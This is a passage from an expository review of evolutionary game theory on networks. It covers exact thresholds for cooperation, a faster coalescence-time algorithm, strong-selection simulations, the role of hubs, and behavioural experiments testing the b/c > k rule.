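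### A faster algorithm

The main obstacle to using the exact method has been the number of equations, which grows with the square of the population size, N. The number of operations needed to solve them by ordinary elimination is proportional to N⁶, so doubling the population multiplies the work by 64. Allen and colleagues used approximate solvers that are much faster on sparse networks, but the Framingham network still took about three and a half hours and the physicists' network took 23 hours.

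*Meeting times on graphs in near-cubic time* (McAvoy, 2026) reduces the work to N⁴ operations, so doubling the population multiplies it by only 16. The algorithm relies on nearly all the equations for different pairs following one pattern. The exception is when both walkers start in the same place, because a member's coalescence time with itself must be zero. If the pattern held there too, all the equations would fit into a single matrix equation relating P, the table of step probabilities pij, to τ, the table of coalescence times. Standard methods can solve that type of equation in about N³ operations.

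McAvoy restores the pattern by adding one unknown correction for each member:

τ − ½Pτ − ½τPᵀ = J + D,

where Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns swapped, every entry of J is 1, and D contains the corrections on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The algorithm finds the corrections that make every member's coalescence time with itself zero, and then solves the completed equation. This leaves N unknowns to find first instead of about N²/2. On the diagonal, the equation shows that each correction is simply −ri, the negative of the remeeting time in the threshold formula above.

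Working out how the corrections affect one another takes most of the computing time. McAvoy proves that this can be done in slightly more than N³ operations, but recommends the N⁴ version in practice because the faster one appears to have a large fixed overhead. On a laptop, the N⁴ version took 7 seconds for a network of 1,000 members, a minute and a half for 2,000, and 26 minutes for 4,000. A standard direct solver took six minutes for 150 members.

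The running time depends only on the number of members, so dense networks take no longer than sparse ones. The coalescence times don't depend on the game, so once they are known, one can test different kinds of help on the same network with little extra computation. But numerical errors grow on networks where random walks spread slowly, such as dense clusters joined by only a few ties.

McAvoy applied the algorithm to eight Facebook networks from American colleges, including Caltech, Reed and Amherst. The networks have between 762 and 2,312 members and mean degrees from 39 to 83. No calculation took much more than three minutes. Regular networks with the same sizes and mean degrees would have thresholds between about 42 and 93. If students helped all their Facebook friends at a separate cost for each, very few kinds of help could meet such a threshold.

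To test how much the arrangement of ties matters, McAvoy also took an email network of 986 people with about 33 neighbours each and shuffled its ties 100 times, keeping each person's number of neighbours the same. The real network's threshold was about 5 per cent higher than that of every shuffled version. In this network, the threshold depends mostly on how many neighbours each person has, and slightly but consistently on who is tied to whom.

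### Adding up payoffs or averaging them

The thresholds above are for payoffs averaged over neighbours. Using total payoffs instead can change the threshold on uneven networks, and Allen and colleagues have a second formula for this case that uses the same coalescence times. The threshold stays at 4 on the line of four, but rises from 3.02 to 3.08 for one person connected to chains of 1, 2 and 2 people. It falls from 3.11 to 2.89 when the chains have 1, 1 and 3 people, and from 3.32 to 3.07 for two neighbours who each have two more neighbours. The choice between average and total payoffs can therefore also change which of two networks is better for cooperation.

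Under pairwise comparison, the choice can decide whether cooperation is possible at all. A cooperator must then do better than a direct neighbour, and with averaged payoffs this requires

b(t2 − t1) > c × t1.

But when nobody is their own neighbour, t2 is always 1 less than t1. On the line of four, for example, t2 is 32/21 and t1 is 53/21. The left side is therefore −b, so cooperation is not favoured on any network, regular or not.

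When payoffs are totalled, cooperation can sometimes spread under pairwise comparison. *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* describes a "rich club" of six people who are tied to everyone, while everyone else is tied only to those six. As the number of outsiders grows, the benefit-to-cost threshold under pairwise comparison approaches 23. Under death-birth updating, no ratio is high enough for cooperation to spread when there are many outsiders. Death-birth updating is usually the more favourable of the two rules, but one can't assume this on very uneven networks.

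### Paying per neighbour or paying once

The threshold also depends on whether a cooperator pays c for each neighbour or only once, and on whether each neighbour receives b in full or has to share it. *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* gives a formula that covers all these cases. The table applies it to the line of four and to a large regular network under death-birth updating. The last column gives that paper's results for a coauthorship network of 379 scientists under imitation updating. All the thresholds in the table are for total payoffs.

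| Cost and benefit | Line of four | Large regular network | 379 scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| c per neighbour, b to each | 4 | k | 7.21 |
| c once, b shared among all neighbours | 2.67 | k | 2.57 |
| c once, b to each | 2.67 | 1 | 0.85 |

Sharing a fixed benefit at a fixed cost doesn't change the threshold on a regular network, but it lowers the threshold on the scientists' network by almost two-thirds. People with few neighbours give each one a large share, and well-connected people receive many of these shares while bearing no more cost than anyone else. Well-connected cooperators can therefore get high payoffs, and they have many neighbours who might copy them.

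Li and colleagues had predicted an effect in this direction. Their approximation for a fixed cost and a shared benefit replaces the mean degree with the harmonic mean, 1 divided by the average of 1/k, which is lower than the mean whenever people have different numbers of neighbours. The approximation agreed well with their simulations of larger networks but is poor for very small ones, giving 1.33 instead of 2.67 for the line of four.

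In the last row, b is what each neighbour receives and c is the cooperator's whole cost, so a cooperator with several neighbours can produce more than it spends even when b is less than c. The threshold of 0.85 therefore does not mean that selection favours wasteful help. When neighbours share the benefit, a threshold below 1 means that selection can favour cooperation even if the total benefit is smaller than the total cost. *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* found such thresholds on some very uneven networks, including rich clubs.

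Even when the threshold is low, cooperation can leave some individuals worse off. If the scientists share a fixed benefit and b/c is just above 2.57, selection favours cooperation, but 75 of the 379 would be worse off in a population of cooperators than in one where nobody helped, because they bear the full cost and receive little benefit. For everyone to be better off, b/c would have to be at least 34. This problem doesn't arise when people incur a separate cost for each neighbour and b exceeds c, because every tie between two cooperators then benefits both.

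Changing only the cost cannot help cooperation spread on a network where the threshold is infinite or negative. How the benefits reach people determines whether any benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough, and the costs affect only how high it must be. For example, if each neighbour receives b in full, incurring the cost once instead of once per neighbour can lower a positive threshold but cannot create one. Dividing b among the neighbours can sometimes create a positive threshold.

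Group projects distribute benefits differently, because contributors get back part of what they put in. *Public goods games on any population structure* (Wang and Su, 2024) extends the coalescence method to a game in which each person hosts a group made up of themselves and their neighbours. Each member of a group can pay c into a pot, which is multiplied by r and split equally among all members.

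When one person is tied to many others who have no other ties, no benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough for selection to favour cooperation in the donation game. In the group game, selection under death-birth updating favours contributing when r exceeds 4, however many people there are. Only the outer people compete with each other, and each belongs to their own group of two and to the central person's group. An outer person who contributes to both groups gives 2c in total and gets rc/2 back from their own small group. Whatever they add to the large group benefits them and all their rivals equally, so contributing gives them an advantage when rc/2 is greater than 2c. Wang and Su find that group games of this kind can support cooperation on almost all networks, so pooling contributions may allow cooperation on a network where the donation game rules it out.

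## Checking the verdict when the game matters a great deal

All of these thresholds, including those for group games, assume weak selection. The formulas can be wrong when payoffs strongly affect whose strategy spreads, as they do when helping takes much of a person's income or greatly reduces an animal's chance to breed.

### What stronger selection changes

Under strong selection, payoffs change how cooperators and defectors are arranged on the network, and doubling a payoff lead no longer doubles its effect.

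This matters most for the first cooperator. With four neighbours and c = 1, its fitness is zero at δ = 0.25, so cooperation cannot take over however large b is, even though the weak-selection threshold for b/c in a large population is 4.

On a ring, a lone cooperator's descendants stay in one row, so we can calculate their exact chance of taking over at any selection strength from the probabilities that a row of each length grows or shrinks. The table gives the results for death-birth updating on a ring of 100 members, with c = 1.

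| Selection strength, δ | Fitness of a lone cooperator | Ratio b/c at which ρC passes 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Close to 1 | 2.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.13 |
| 0.5 | 0 | none |

The threshold hardly changes until the first cooperator cannot reproduce at all. The weak-selection formula is much less reliable for the size of the effect. With b = 3 and δ = 0.4, it gives a lone cooperator a 19 per cent chance of taking over, but the exact figure is about 5 per cent.

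### Why there is no general formula

On most networks, cooperators can form far more patterns than a single row. Ibsen-Jensen, Chatterjee and Nowak (2016), in *The computational complexity of ecological and evolutionary spatial dynamics*, proved that no efficient method can work for every game and network unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check that quickly. Most computer scientists expect the two classes to differ, but nobody has proved it.

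The proof uses a newcomer that gains 1 from each resident neighbour and loses 1 from each neighbour of its own type, so it stops reproducing once half of its neighbours are of its own type. For any logical formula of a standard kind, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues construct a network on which this newcomer can take over only if some choice of true and false values makes the formula true. A fast test of whether takeover is possible would therefore solve a famously hard problem in logic. Estimating the probability of takeover is harder still, at least as hard as counting all the choices of values that make such a formula true.

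This is a worst-case result. The proof uses a game other than the donation game and networks built for the purpose, so the theorem does not show that any particular social network is hard to analyse. In a fully mixed population, the exact calculation stays easy at any selection strength. But the theorem makes it unlikely that the coalescence method has a strong-selection counterpart that works on every network.

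The usual alternative is to simulate the process many times and count the takeovers. Brewster and colleagues prove that a randomised algorithm can estimate a newcomer's chance of takeover in polynomial time if the newcomer has a fixed reproductive advantage that is large enough. On a network where members have between 2 and 20 neighbours, the newcomer must reproduce more than 100 times as fast as the residents. If half of the updates are death-birth, any advantage is enough. These guarantees don't cover games, in which a cooperator's advantage depends on its neighbours.

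### Costs of a few per cent

The exact thresholds remain useful somewhat beyond weak selection. Allen and colleagues found them still accurate when cooperating cost 2.5 per cent of baseline fitness, which is the measured cost of a cooperative behaviour in yeast. They tested networks of 100 members, including scale-free and small-world ones, and started every run with one cooperator in a random place. Without selection, cooperators would take over in about 5,000 of the 500,000 runs for each case, so the random error was about 1.4 per cent.

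Further simulations summed the payoffs but used a smaller δ, 0.001, because a well-connected member receives so many of them. Even a cooperator with 50 neighbours then bears a cost of only 5 per cent. These tests support using the exact threshold when helping reduces someone's success by a few per cent, but they provide no evidence about costs of 20 or 50 per cent.

### More neighbours under strong selection

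Iyer and Killingback (2016), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, simulated the donation game with much stronger selection in populations of 10,000, half of whom cooperated at the start. At each step, a random member and one of its neighbours each played with one randomly drawn partner. The member was then more likely to copy the neighbour the more the neighbour had earned relative to it. The probability was 50 per cent if their payoffs were equal and 73 per cent if the neighbour had earned more by the full benefit b.

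The simulations, averaged over 50 runs of 10,000 generations, used regular networks, scale-free networks and networks with an exponential distribution of neighbours. On all three, the population switched abruptly from nearly all cooperators to nearly all defectors close to b/c = k − 1, where k is the mean number of neighbours. With b/c = 10, for example, cooperation collapsed at about 11 neighbours. The switch was sharpest on regular networks, and scale-free networks had the least cooperation overall. The same condition was a reasonable approximation on four real networks, whose mean number of neighbours ranged from 5 to 48.

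This threshold is surprising because each member compares itself with a single neighbour, and pairwise comparison has no threshold under weak selection. The formulas for qC and qD may explain this. If a cooperator and a neighbouring defector can never draw each other as partners, the cooperator's expected lead is b(qC − qD) − c, or b/(k − 1) − c, which is positive exactly when b/c exceeds k − 1. However, Iyer and Killingback describe drawing partners from all neighbours, so the defector sometimes draws the cooperator beside it. Under weak selection, this puts the defector ahead by c whatever the value of b. Either the program excluded these draws or strong selection changed the mix of neighbours. The results are good evidence that more neighbours make cooperation harder under strong selection, but weaker evidence that k − 1 is the threshold for pairwise comparison in general.

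In *Social dilemmas, network reciprocity, and small-world property*, Pereira, Ferreira and colleagues (2024) studied small-world networks, which combine tightly knit neighbourhoods with a few long-range ties. They compared networks with 4 and 16 neighbours per member and also found that the Prisoner's Dilemma became harsher for cooperators as the numbers of neighbours and triangles (three members all linked to one another) rose.

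Several things change at once in this comparison. On the rings from which the researchers built their networks, the share of pairs of a member's neighbours that are tied to each other rises from 50 to 70 per cent. That may not matter much, since clustering had no appreciable effect in Iyer and Killingback's simulations. But Pereira and colleagues also summed payoffs over all neighbours, so selection became stronger as k increased. Because they varied the gain from exploiting a cooperator separately from the loss from being exploited, their results do not give a threshold in b/c.

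### Can hubs rescue cooperation?

The main counterclaim comes from simulations of scale-free networks, in which a few members, called hubs, are extremely well connected. In 2005 Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco argued in *Scale-free networks provide a unifying framework for the emergence of cooperation* that these networks strongly promote cooperation, which would mean that hubs help it.

Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, explain how hubs can do this. In their game, two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns T (the temptation to defect, between 1 and 2) from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are zero. Cooperating and defecting hubs both initially earn far more than their neighbours because they play more games, so their neighbours copy them. A cooperating hub then earns even more from its new cooperating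 neighbours, while a defecting hub ends up surrounded by defectors and loses its income. When a cooperating hub meets a defecting one, the defecting hub usually switches to cooperation, and its followers soon do the same. In a run at T = 1.5, the last defecting hub switched after about 16,000 rounds, and cooperation then rose rapidly.

This mechanism depends on summing payoffs. On networks with a mean of four neighbours, Szolnoki and colleagues moved gradually from summed to averaged payoffs. Cooperators dominated for all values of T when payoffs were summed, but practically died out above T = 1.2 when payoffs were averaged, much as on regular networks. Even a small weight on the sums let cooperators occupy most hubs, but the hubs changed strategy more often and no longer spread cooperation reliably. *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009) also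 reports far more cooperation with summed than with averaged payoffs, especially on scale-free networks.

*Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks* shows that adding the same constant to every payoff in the game can change the outcome when payoffs are summed, but not when they are averaged. If the constant is 1, a hub with 50 neighbours gains 50 and a member with one neighbour gains 1, so others become more likely to copy the hub whatever its strategy. When payoffs are summed, the choice of which outcome has a payoff of zero therefore needs a justification. In the game of Szolnoki and colleagues, a cooperator loses nothing by meeting a defector. In the donation game, a cooperating hub with 50 neighbours gives up 50c, and if half of them cooperate it breaks even only at b/c = 2.

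The advantage of summed payoffs also shrinks as networks become better connected. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014) started with rare cooperators and found that a higher mean degree reduced cooperation when payoffs were summed but increased it when they were averaged. The increase conflicts with the finding of Iyer and Killingback, whose members played with one partner at a time and so did not earn more by having more neighbours. The different starting shares of cooperators may partly explain this conflict. In *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts conclude that structure alone cannot sustain cooperation on uneven networks with high average connectivity.

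Hubs may therefore help cooperation spread where each extra contact adds to a person's success and most people have few contacts. They give little reason to expect cooperation where the average person has dozens.

### The same degree, but different outcomes

Every regular network of 10,000 members with eight neighbours each has a threshold of 8.01 under weak selection, but such networks can behave very differently under strong selection.

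*Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games* (Segovia-Martin, 2026) compares a grid on which members also play with their diagonal neighbours with a random regular network. Both networks had 10,000 members, each with eight neighbours, and about half of the members cooperated at the start. At every step, all members simultaneously copied their most successful neighbour if that neighbour had scored higher than they had. Members again scored 1 for mutual cooperation, T for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the final share of cooperators, averaged over 1,000 runs.

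| Temptation, T | Grid | Random regular network |
|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 43% | about 0.1% |
| 1.65 | 21% | about 0.1% |
| 1.67 | 0.02% | about 0.1% |

Different clusters protect cooperators on the two networks. On the grid, a three-by-three block can survive because its central member has eight cooperating neighbours and earns 8. The other eight members border the central one, so they keep copying it. A defector outside the block earns at most 3T, while a cooperator in the middle of a side earns 5, so an isolated block grows as long as T is below 5/3. The random network has no such blocks. Cooperators there typically survive in stars, where a central cooperator has eight cooperating neighbours who are mostly not linked to each other.

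A random start seldom produces a complete block or star, and stray cooperators nearby can prevent one from forming by raising the payoffs of neighbouring defectors. Just above T = 5/3, the grid retained about two cooperators per run on average, equivalent to one block of nine in every four runs. Cooperation was already declining at values of T below 5/3, where complete blocks can still grow, because irregular clusters had stopped expanding.

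These values of T are not benefit-to-cost ratios, because the payoff matrix is not a donation game. A player gains T − 1 by defecting against a cooperator and nothing by defecting against a defector, whereas in a donation game the gain is the fixed cost c in both cases.

We can, however, calculate what the same clusters would do in a donation game if everyone copied their most successful neighbour:

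| Isolated starting group | Survives if | Grows if |
|---|---|---|
| One cooperator | never | never |
| Block of nine on the grid | b/c is at least 1.6 | b/c is above 4 |
| Star of nine on the random network | b/c is at least 1.14 | never |

The central member of the block earns 8b − 8c, a member in the middle of a side earns 5b − 8c, and the best-placed defector earns 3b. These payoffs give the two limits for the block. A star cannot grow because its outer members earn b − 8c, while the defectors next to them earn b.

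At b/c = 5, a block of nine cooperators would spread across the grid, but a single cooperator would disappear at once. Weak selection would work against both. Under strong selection, whether cooperation spreads depends on the arrangement of ties, the update rule and the starting state as well as the number of neighbours.

### A protocol for simulations

A program should first reproduce a case with a known answer, such as a ring or a fully mixed population. *Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Hindersin, Wu and colleagues, 2019) compares the accuracy and speed of methods for such cases. The simulation then requires five choices.

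1. Update rule: use the rule by which the population actually replaces or copies strategies. Assuming death-birth updating where people compare themselves with one neighbour makes cooperation look too easy. So does letting members play against themselves, as Pereira and colleagues found. Members should normally update one at a time, since Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, note that real decisions are often not simultaneous. Replacing everyone at once under death-birth updating makes cooperation look too hard, because parents never live alongside their offspring.

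2. Selection strength: match δ to the measured effect of helping on success, and try weaker and stronger values. With summed payoffs, a δ chosen for averages exaggerates selection. If the program then sets negative fitness to zero, lone cooperators cannot reproduce and cooperation looks too hard.

3. Number of runs: continue until there are enough takeovers, not just enough runs. To detect a 5 per cent departure from 1/N, one needs about 1,600 takeovers, which means some 160,000 runs for 100 members and 16 million for 10,000. Too few runs can mislead in either direction, but they often produce no takeovers at all, which makes cooperation look hopeless. If the network is random, generate many versions of it, because a single unusual one can also bias the result either way.

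4. Starting state: place one cooperator at random among defectors, and do separate runs with one defector among cooperators. Starting with half the population cooperating, or with a ready-made cluster, usually makes cooperation look too easy because it skips the stage at which cooperators are most exposed. Placing the first cooperator on a hub has the same effect under death-birth updating, since a newcomer there has more than a 1/N chance even without the game.

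5. Stopping condition: run until only one strategy remains, and report any unfinished runs separately. Allen and colleagues stopped at 400,000 steps and counted only completed takeovers, which can slightly understate the chance of fixation. If a simulation instead measures the share of cooperators at a fixed time, stopping early understates cooperation when clusters are still growing and overstates it when they are shrinking. In Segovia-Martin's runs on the grid, about 60 clusters were still changing after 100 steps for T between 1.60 and 1.66, so the shares of 43 and 21 per cent are snapshots and not final levels.

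## What experiments with people show

Simulated players follow whatever update rule the programmer chose, so only experiments can show whether people on a network behave as the models assume. Ohtsuki and colleagues proposed such an experiment when they published their rule in 2006. People would play a Prisoner's Dilemma once on a given network, and more of them should cooperate if each has few neighbours.

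The main experiments since then have used many rounds instead of one. This is arguably a better test, because the rule describes how strategies spread by copying, and people can't copy a successful neighbour until they have seen some payoffs. A single round would mostly measure the habits people already had.

### A direct test of the rule

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) designed the experiments in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* around the condition b/c > k. They placed players on a ring, each connected to the nearest one, two or three people on either side. In each round, a player either did nothing or paid 10 points per neighbour to give every neighbour b points. After each round, players saw what each neighbour had chosen and earned. Players on the fixed rings kept the same neighbours throughout, while in the control sessions the researchers reshuffled everyone's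 position before every round.

The first experiment had 109 participants from Yale in 13 sessions of about eight people. Everyone had two neighbours, b/c was 6 and the game lasted 50 rounds. Cooperation showed no significant trend on fixed rings, and its trend was significantly more negative when players were reshuffled. In the second half of the game, the odds that a player cooperated were less than half as high with reshuffling as without it.

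For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 1,163 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They combined 2, 4 and 6 neighbours with benefit-to-cost ratios of 2, 4 and 6. For the three combinations in which the ratio exceeds the number of neighbours, they also ran reshuffled controls. Each condition had four sessions of 15 rounds, with an average of 24 players per session. The players didn't know how long the game would last.

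Cooperation started at similar levels whether or not b/c exceeded k. From round 9 onwards, it held steady on the fixed rings where b/c was above k and kept falling on the others. By the final round, the odds of cooperating were about twice as high where b/c exceeded k, and about 1.6 times as high after the researchers allowed for the effect of b/c itself. Rings where b/c equalled k had no more cooperation than those where it was lower. With reshuffling, cooperation declined even though b/c exceeded k.

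The correction for population size doesn't change which combinations should succeed. With 24 players, the exact thresholds are 2.2, 5.5 and 11 for two, four and six neighbours. But with four neighbours, b/c was 6, only slightly above the threshold. It would have been below the threshold in a session with fewer than 20 players, and the smallest session had 15.

On the fixed rings where b/c exceeded k, cooperation was steady only in the second half of the game. Over all 15 rounds, the odds of cooperating fell by about 3 per cent per round on these rings, compared with 7 per cent on the other fixed rings and 6 per cent with reshuffling. So favourable conditions slowed the decline and then stopped it, but didn't make cooperation spread.

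Where b/c exceeded k, the share of cooperators among a player's neighbours was about 14 percentage points higher for cooperators than for defectors. In the other conditions there was no such difference. To earn more than defectors on average, cooperators need a gap larger than c/b, which is 17 points when b/c is 6 and 25 points when it is 4. Defectors still earned slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Roughly equal earnings could explain why cooperation stopped falling, but people who copy high earners would have no reason to start cooperating.

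The experiment only partly supports the simpler prediction that fewer neighbours mean more cooperation. At b/c = 6, final cooperation was higher with four neighbours than with two, but this difference may be due to chance, since there were only four sessions per condition.

### Experiments in which the network made no difference

These results were unusual. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), a review, notes that numerous experiments had failed to find stable cooperation on networks.

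In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) divided 400 German biology students into 25 groups of 16. Each group played 25 rounds on a four-by-four grid whose opposite edges joined up, so everyone had four neighbours. A player earned €0.30 from mutual cooperation, €0.40 from defecting against a cooperator, €0.10 from mutual defection and nothing from cooperating with a defector. In fifteen groups players kept the same neighbours throughout, and in the other ten they got new ones every round. In both treatments about 70 per cent of players cooperated at the start and cooperation then declined, with no significant difference between the two.

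In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) placed 169 students in Madrid on a larger grid, 13 by 13, with eight neighbours each. Mutual cooperation paid 7 cents, defecting against a cooperator paid 10, and a player whose partner defected got nothing whatever they chose. The students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 with reshuffled neighbours and 58 with fixed neighbours again. Cooperation began above 50 per cent in the first part but levelled off after about 25 rounds. With reshuffling it stayed near 20 per cent. It recovered to 32 per cent when neighbours were fixed again, then fell back to about the same level as before.

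In *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, Suri and Watts (2010) compared five networks of 24 players. Every player had five neighbours, but the arrangement of ties ranged from four separate, fully connected groups of six to a random regular network. In each of ten rounds, players received 10 points and decided how many to contribute. Every contributed point gave 0.4 points to the contributor and 0.4 to each neighbour. Contributions fell over the game in much the same way on all five networks.

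Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues ran the largest experiment, with 1,229 pupils aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in the Spanish region of Aragón, and reported it in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012). They placed 625 pupils on a grid with four neighbours each, and the other 604 on a network where most pupils had few neighbours but a small number had up to 16. The payoffs had the same proportions as in the Madrid experiment. Over 51 rounds with fixed neighbours, cooperation fell from about 60 per cent to about 30 per cent on both networks. When the researchers then reshuffled the neighbours every round, cooperation was low from the start.

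On the uneven network, there was no statistically significant trend between a pupil's number of neighbours and how much they cooperated. Few pupils had many neighbours, so the evidence about those who did is weak. This result also compares pupils within one network, whereas b/c > k concerns the network as a whole.

### Whether b/c exceeded the threshold

Rand and colleagues argue that most of these experiments found no benefit from a fixed network because b/c was too low. The German students had four neighbours and a b/c of 3, since defecting always earned them €0.10 more and a partner's cooperation was always worth €0.30. In Suri and Watts's game, a player lost 0.6 points for each point contributed, after their own return, or 0.12 per neighbour. Each neighbour gained 0.4, so b/c was 3.33. Rand and colleagues put it at 2.67, but both values are well below five, the number of neighbours.

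The two Spanish experiments have no single b/c, because defecting gained 3 units against a cooperator and nothing against a defector. Rand and colleagues use a more general ratio, the total gain from having a cooperating partner divided by the total gain from defecting. This ratio equals b/c in a donation game, and with the Spanish payoffs it is (7 + 10)/(3 + 0), or 5.67.

The table compares these ratios with the exact thresholds for regular networks of the same size. The thresholds assume death-birth updating and weak selection.

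| Experiment | Players per network | Neighbours | b/c or equivalent | Threshold | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | fell, as with reshuffling |
| Suri and Watts | 24 | 5 | 3.33 | 7.9 | fell on all five networks |
| Grujić and colleagues | 169 | 8 | 5.67 | 8.7 | fell to about the reshuffled level |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, grid | 625 | 4 | 5.67 | 4.04 | fell to about 30% |
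| Rand and colleagues, first experiment | about 8 | 2 | 6 | about 3 | no significant trend |
| Rand and colleagues, second experiment | about 24 | 2 | 4 or 6 | 2.2 | fell, then held steady |
| Rand and colleagues, second experiment | about 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | fell, then held steady |

In the first three experiments the benefit-to-cost ratio was below the threshold, so their results don't contradict the rule. With 16 players, the German students would have needed a ratio above 7, more than twice what they had. Suri and Watts's finding also fits the theory because rearranging the ties of a connected regular network does not change its threshold.

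The same explanation applies to the fixed networks in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011). Cooperation failed on these networks, where b/c was 2 and players had an average of 3.25 neighbours. It stayed high only when players could often choose new neighbours.

The Aragón experiment is the main evidence against the rule, because cooperation failed even though the benefit-to-cost ratio of 5.67 was well above the grid's threshold of 4.04. Rand and colleagues object that each network ran only once, which gives two independent observations, and that school pupils may have experimented more than older players. The first objection seems weak, because a grid of 625 people contains many neighbourhoods that are far apart, and cooperation would have had to fail by chance in most of them. The second is plausible, but they offer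 no evidence for it.

Rand and colleagues discuss one other experiment that exceeded the threshold without producing stable cooperation. In 2007, Oliver Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel used b/c = 5 with four neighbours. Their participants had to work out the payoffs from the results of each round, so they probably tried both actions often to learn the game.

### Do people copy those who earn more?

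Meeting the threshold should help only if people copy successful neighbours. In the German experiment, 62 per cent of decisions initially matched the action of the most successful player in the neighbourhood, and this share rose over time. But the figure is hard to interpret. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (2012), Grujić, Röhl and colleagues reanalysed the data and pointed out that the most successful player was nearly always a defector, so anyone who defected for any reason appeared to be imitating.

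To separate imitation from coincidence, the researchers kept each player's sequence of actions but moved the players to random places on the grid. The real data contained slightly more apparent imitation than the shuffled data, a statistically significant difference. The same test on the Madrid experiment found no more imitation than chance would produce. In Aragón, the payoff differences that pupils saw did not predict whether they cooperated next.

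Neighbours' previous choices were a better predictor. In Madrid, people who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours had cooperated too. People who had just defected were unlikely to cooperate, however many of their neighbours had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues call this pattern moody conditional cooperation. It also appeared among the Aragón pupils and in the reanalysis of the German data.

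These patterns are correlations, but Suri and Watts tested the effect of neighbours' behaviour directly by replacing four of the 24 players with programs that always contributed everything or always contributed nothing. People contributed more on networks with generous programs and less on those with selfish ones, but the programs did not affect their neighbours' neighbours. People next to two generous programs gave less than people next to one, which suggests that some people free-ride when their neighbours are too generous. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier evidence that cooperation is contagious on both fixed and reshuffled networks, so this kind of influence doesn't require lasting ties.

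If people respond to what their neighbours do rather than what those neighbours earn, a network may have little effect on the level of cooperation. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) modelled a mix of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators based on experimental data. In the model, the level of cooperation was the same on very different networks as in a fully mixed population. The Aragón experiment confirmed this prediction, although the model did not predict the slow decline in cooperation over the rounds. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) described the Aragón data well with a model that ignores the network.

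Spontaneous changes of behaviour also matter, because they break up clusters of cooperators. In the German experiment, cooperators whose four neighbours all cooperated still switched to defection 28 per cent of the time, although this figure rests on only 45 cases. Traulsen and colleagues found that simulations with this much random switching gave almost the same results whether neighbours were fixed or reshuffled.

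Rand and colleagues reply that the switching may be a response to unfavourable payoffs. In their online experiment, cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched 14.1 per cent of the time where b/c was at or below k, but only 5.1 per cent where it was above. They calculate that a rate of 5.1 per cent raises the large-population threshold to between 3 and 3.5 with two neighbours and to about 5 with four. In their successful combinations, b/c still exceeds these values. But the calculation leaves out the correction for small populations, which alone raises the threshold for four neighbours to 5.5. Together, the two effects may leave no margin at b/c = 6.

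Rand and colleagues also suggest that people might focus on payoffs when they can see them, but this doesn't explain the difference between the experiments, since players in Madrid and Aragón could also see their neighbours' payoffs. The suggestion is more relevant to Suri and Watts's game, where players saw their neighbours' contributions but not their earnings.

A different explanation doesn't require copying. When b/c exceeds k, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earns b − ck, which is more than the zero it would earn if everybody defected. Rand and colleagues point out that people who cooperate as long as they don't lose by it would therefore also follow the rule b/c > k. Varying the population size could distinguish this from imitation. With four neighbours and b/c = 6, selection under death-birth updating disfavours cooperation in a group of 15, but a cooperator there still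 needs only one cooperating neighbour to earn more than zero.

This explanation also fits the Aragón experiment poorly. A cooperator there could never earn less than zero, so people who only wanted to avoid a loss would have had no reason to stop cooperating, yet cooperation fell by about half.

### Repeated play and short games

The models assume unconditional strategies, but people who keep the same neighbours for many rounds can reward and punish them. Reshuffling prevents this and also breaks up clusters of cooperators. The controls used by Rand and colleagues therefore show that lasting ties helped, but not whether they did so through clustering or reciprocity.

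Rand and colleagues answer that ties also lasted in the unsuccessful experiments, yet cooperation fell, which shows that repetition alone is not enough. But reciprocity may also work better with fewer neighbours. Players have to treat all their neighbours alike, so retaliating against a defector also punishes any neighbours who cooperate. That means at most one cooperator if the player has two neighbours, but up to five if the player has six. Reciprocity could therefore produce some of the same dependence on k, the number of neighbours.

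*Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* provides some evidence that people reciprocate. With fixed neighbours, people who had just cooperated responded to cooperation with more cooperation, but with reshuffled neighbours they did the opposite. The German students, however, behaved much the same in both treatments. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) adds that letting people decide separately about each neighbour has increased cooperation on fixed networks. One would expect this if people want to reciprocate and having to make a single choice for all their neighbours makes that harder.

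The experiments were also shorter than the simulations. In Szolnoki and colleagues' simulation, the last defecting hub took about 16,000 rounds to switch, while people played 10 to 60 rounds at a stretch. *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), a commentary on the German experiment, describes exploration as preventing cooperation over the time experiments can cover, which leaves open what might happen later.

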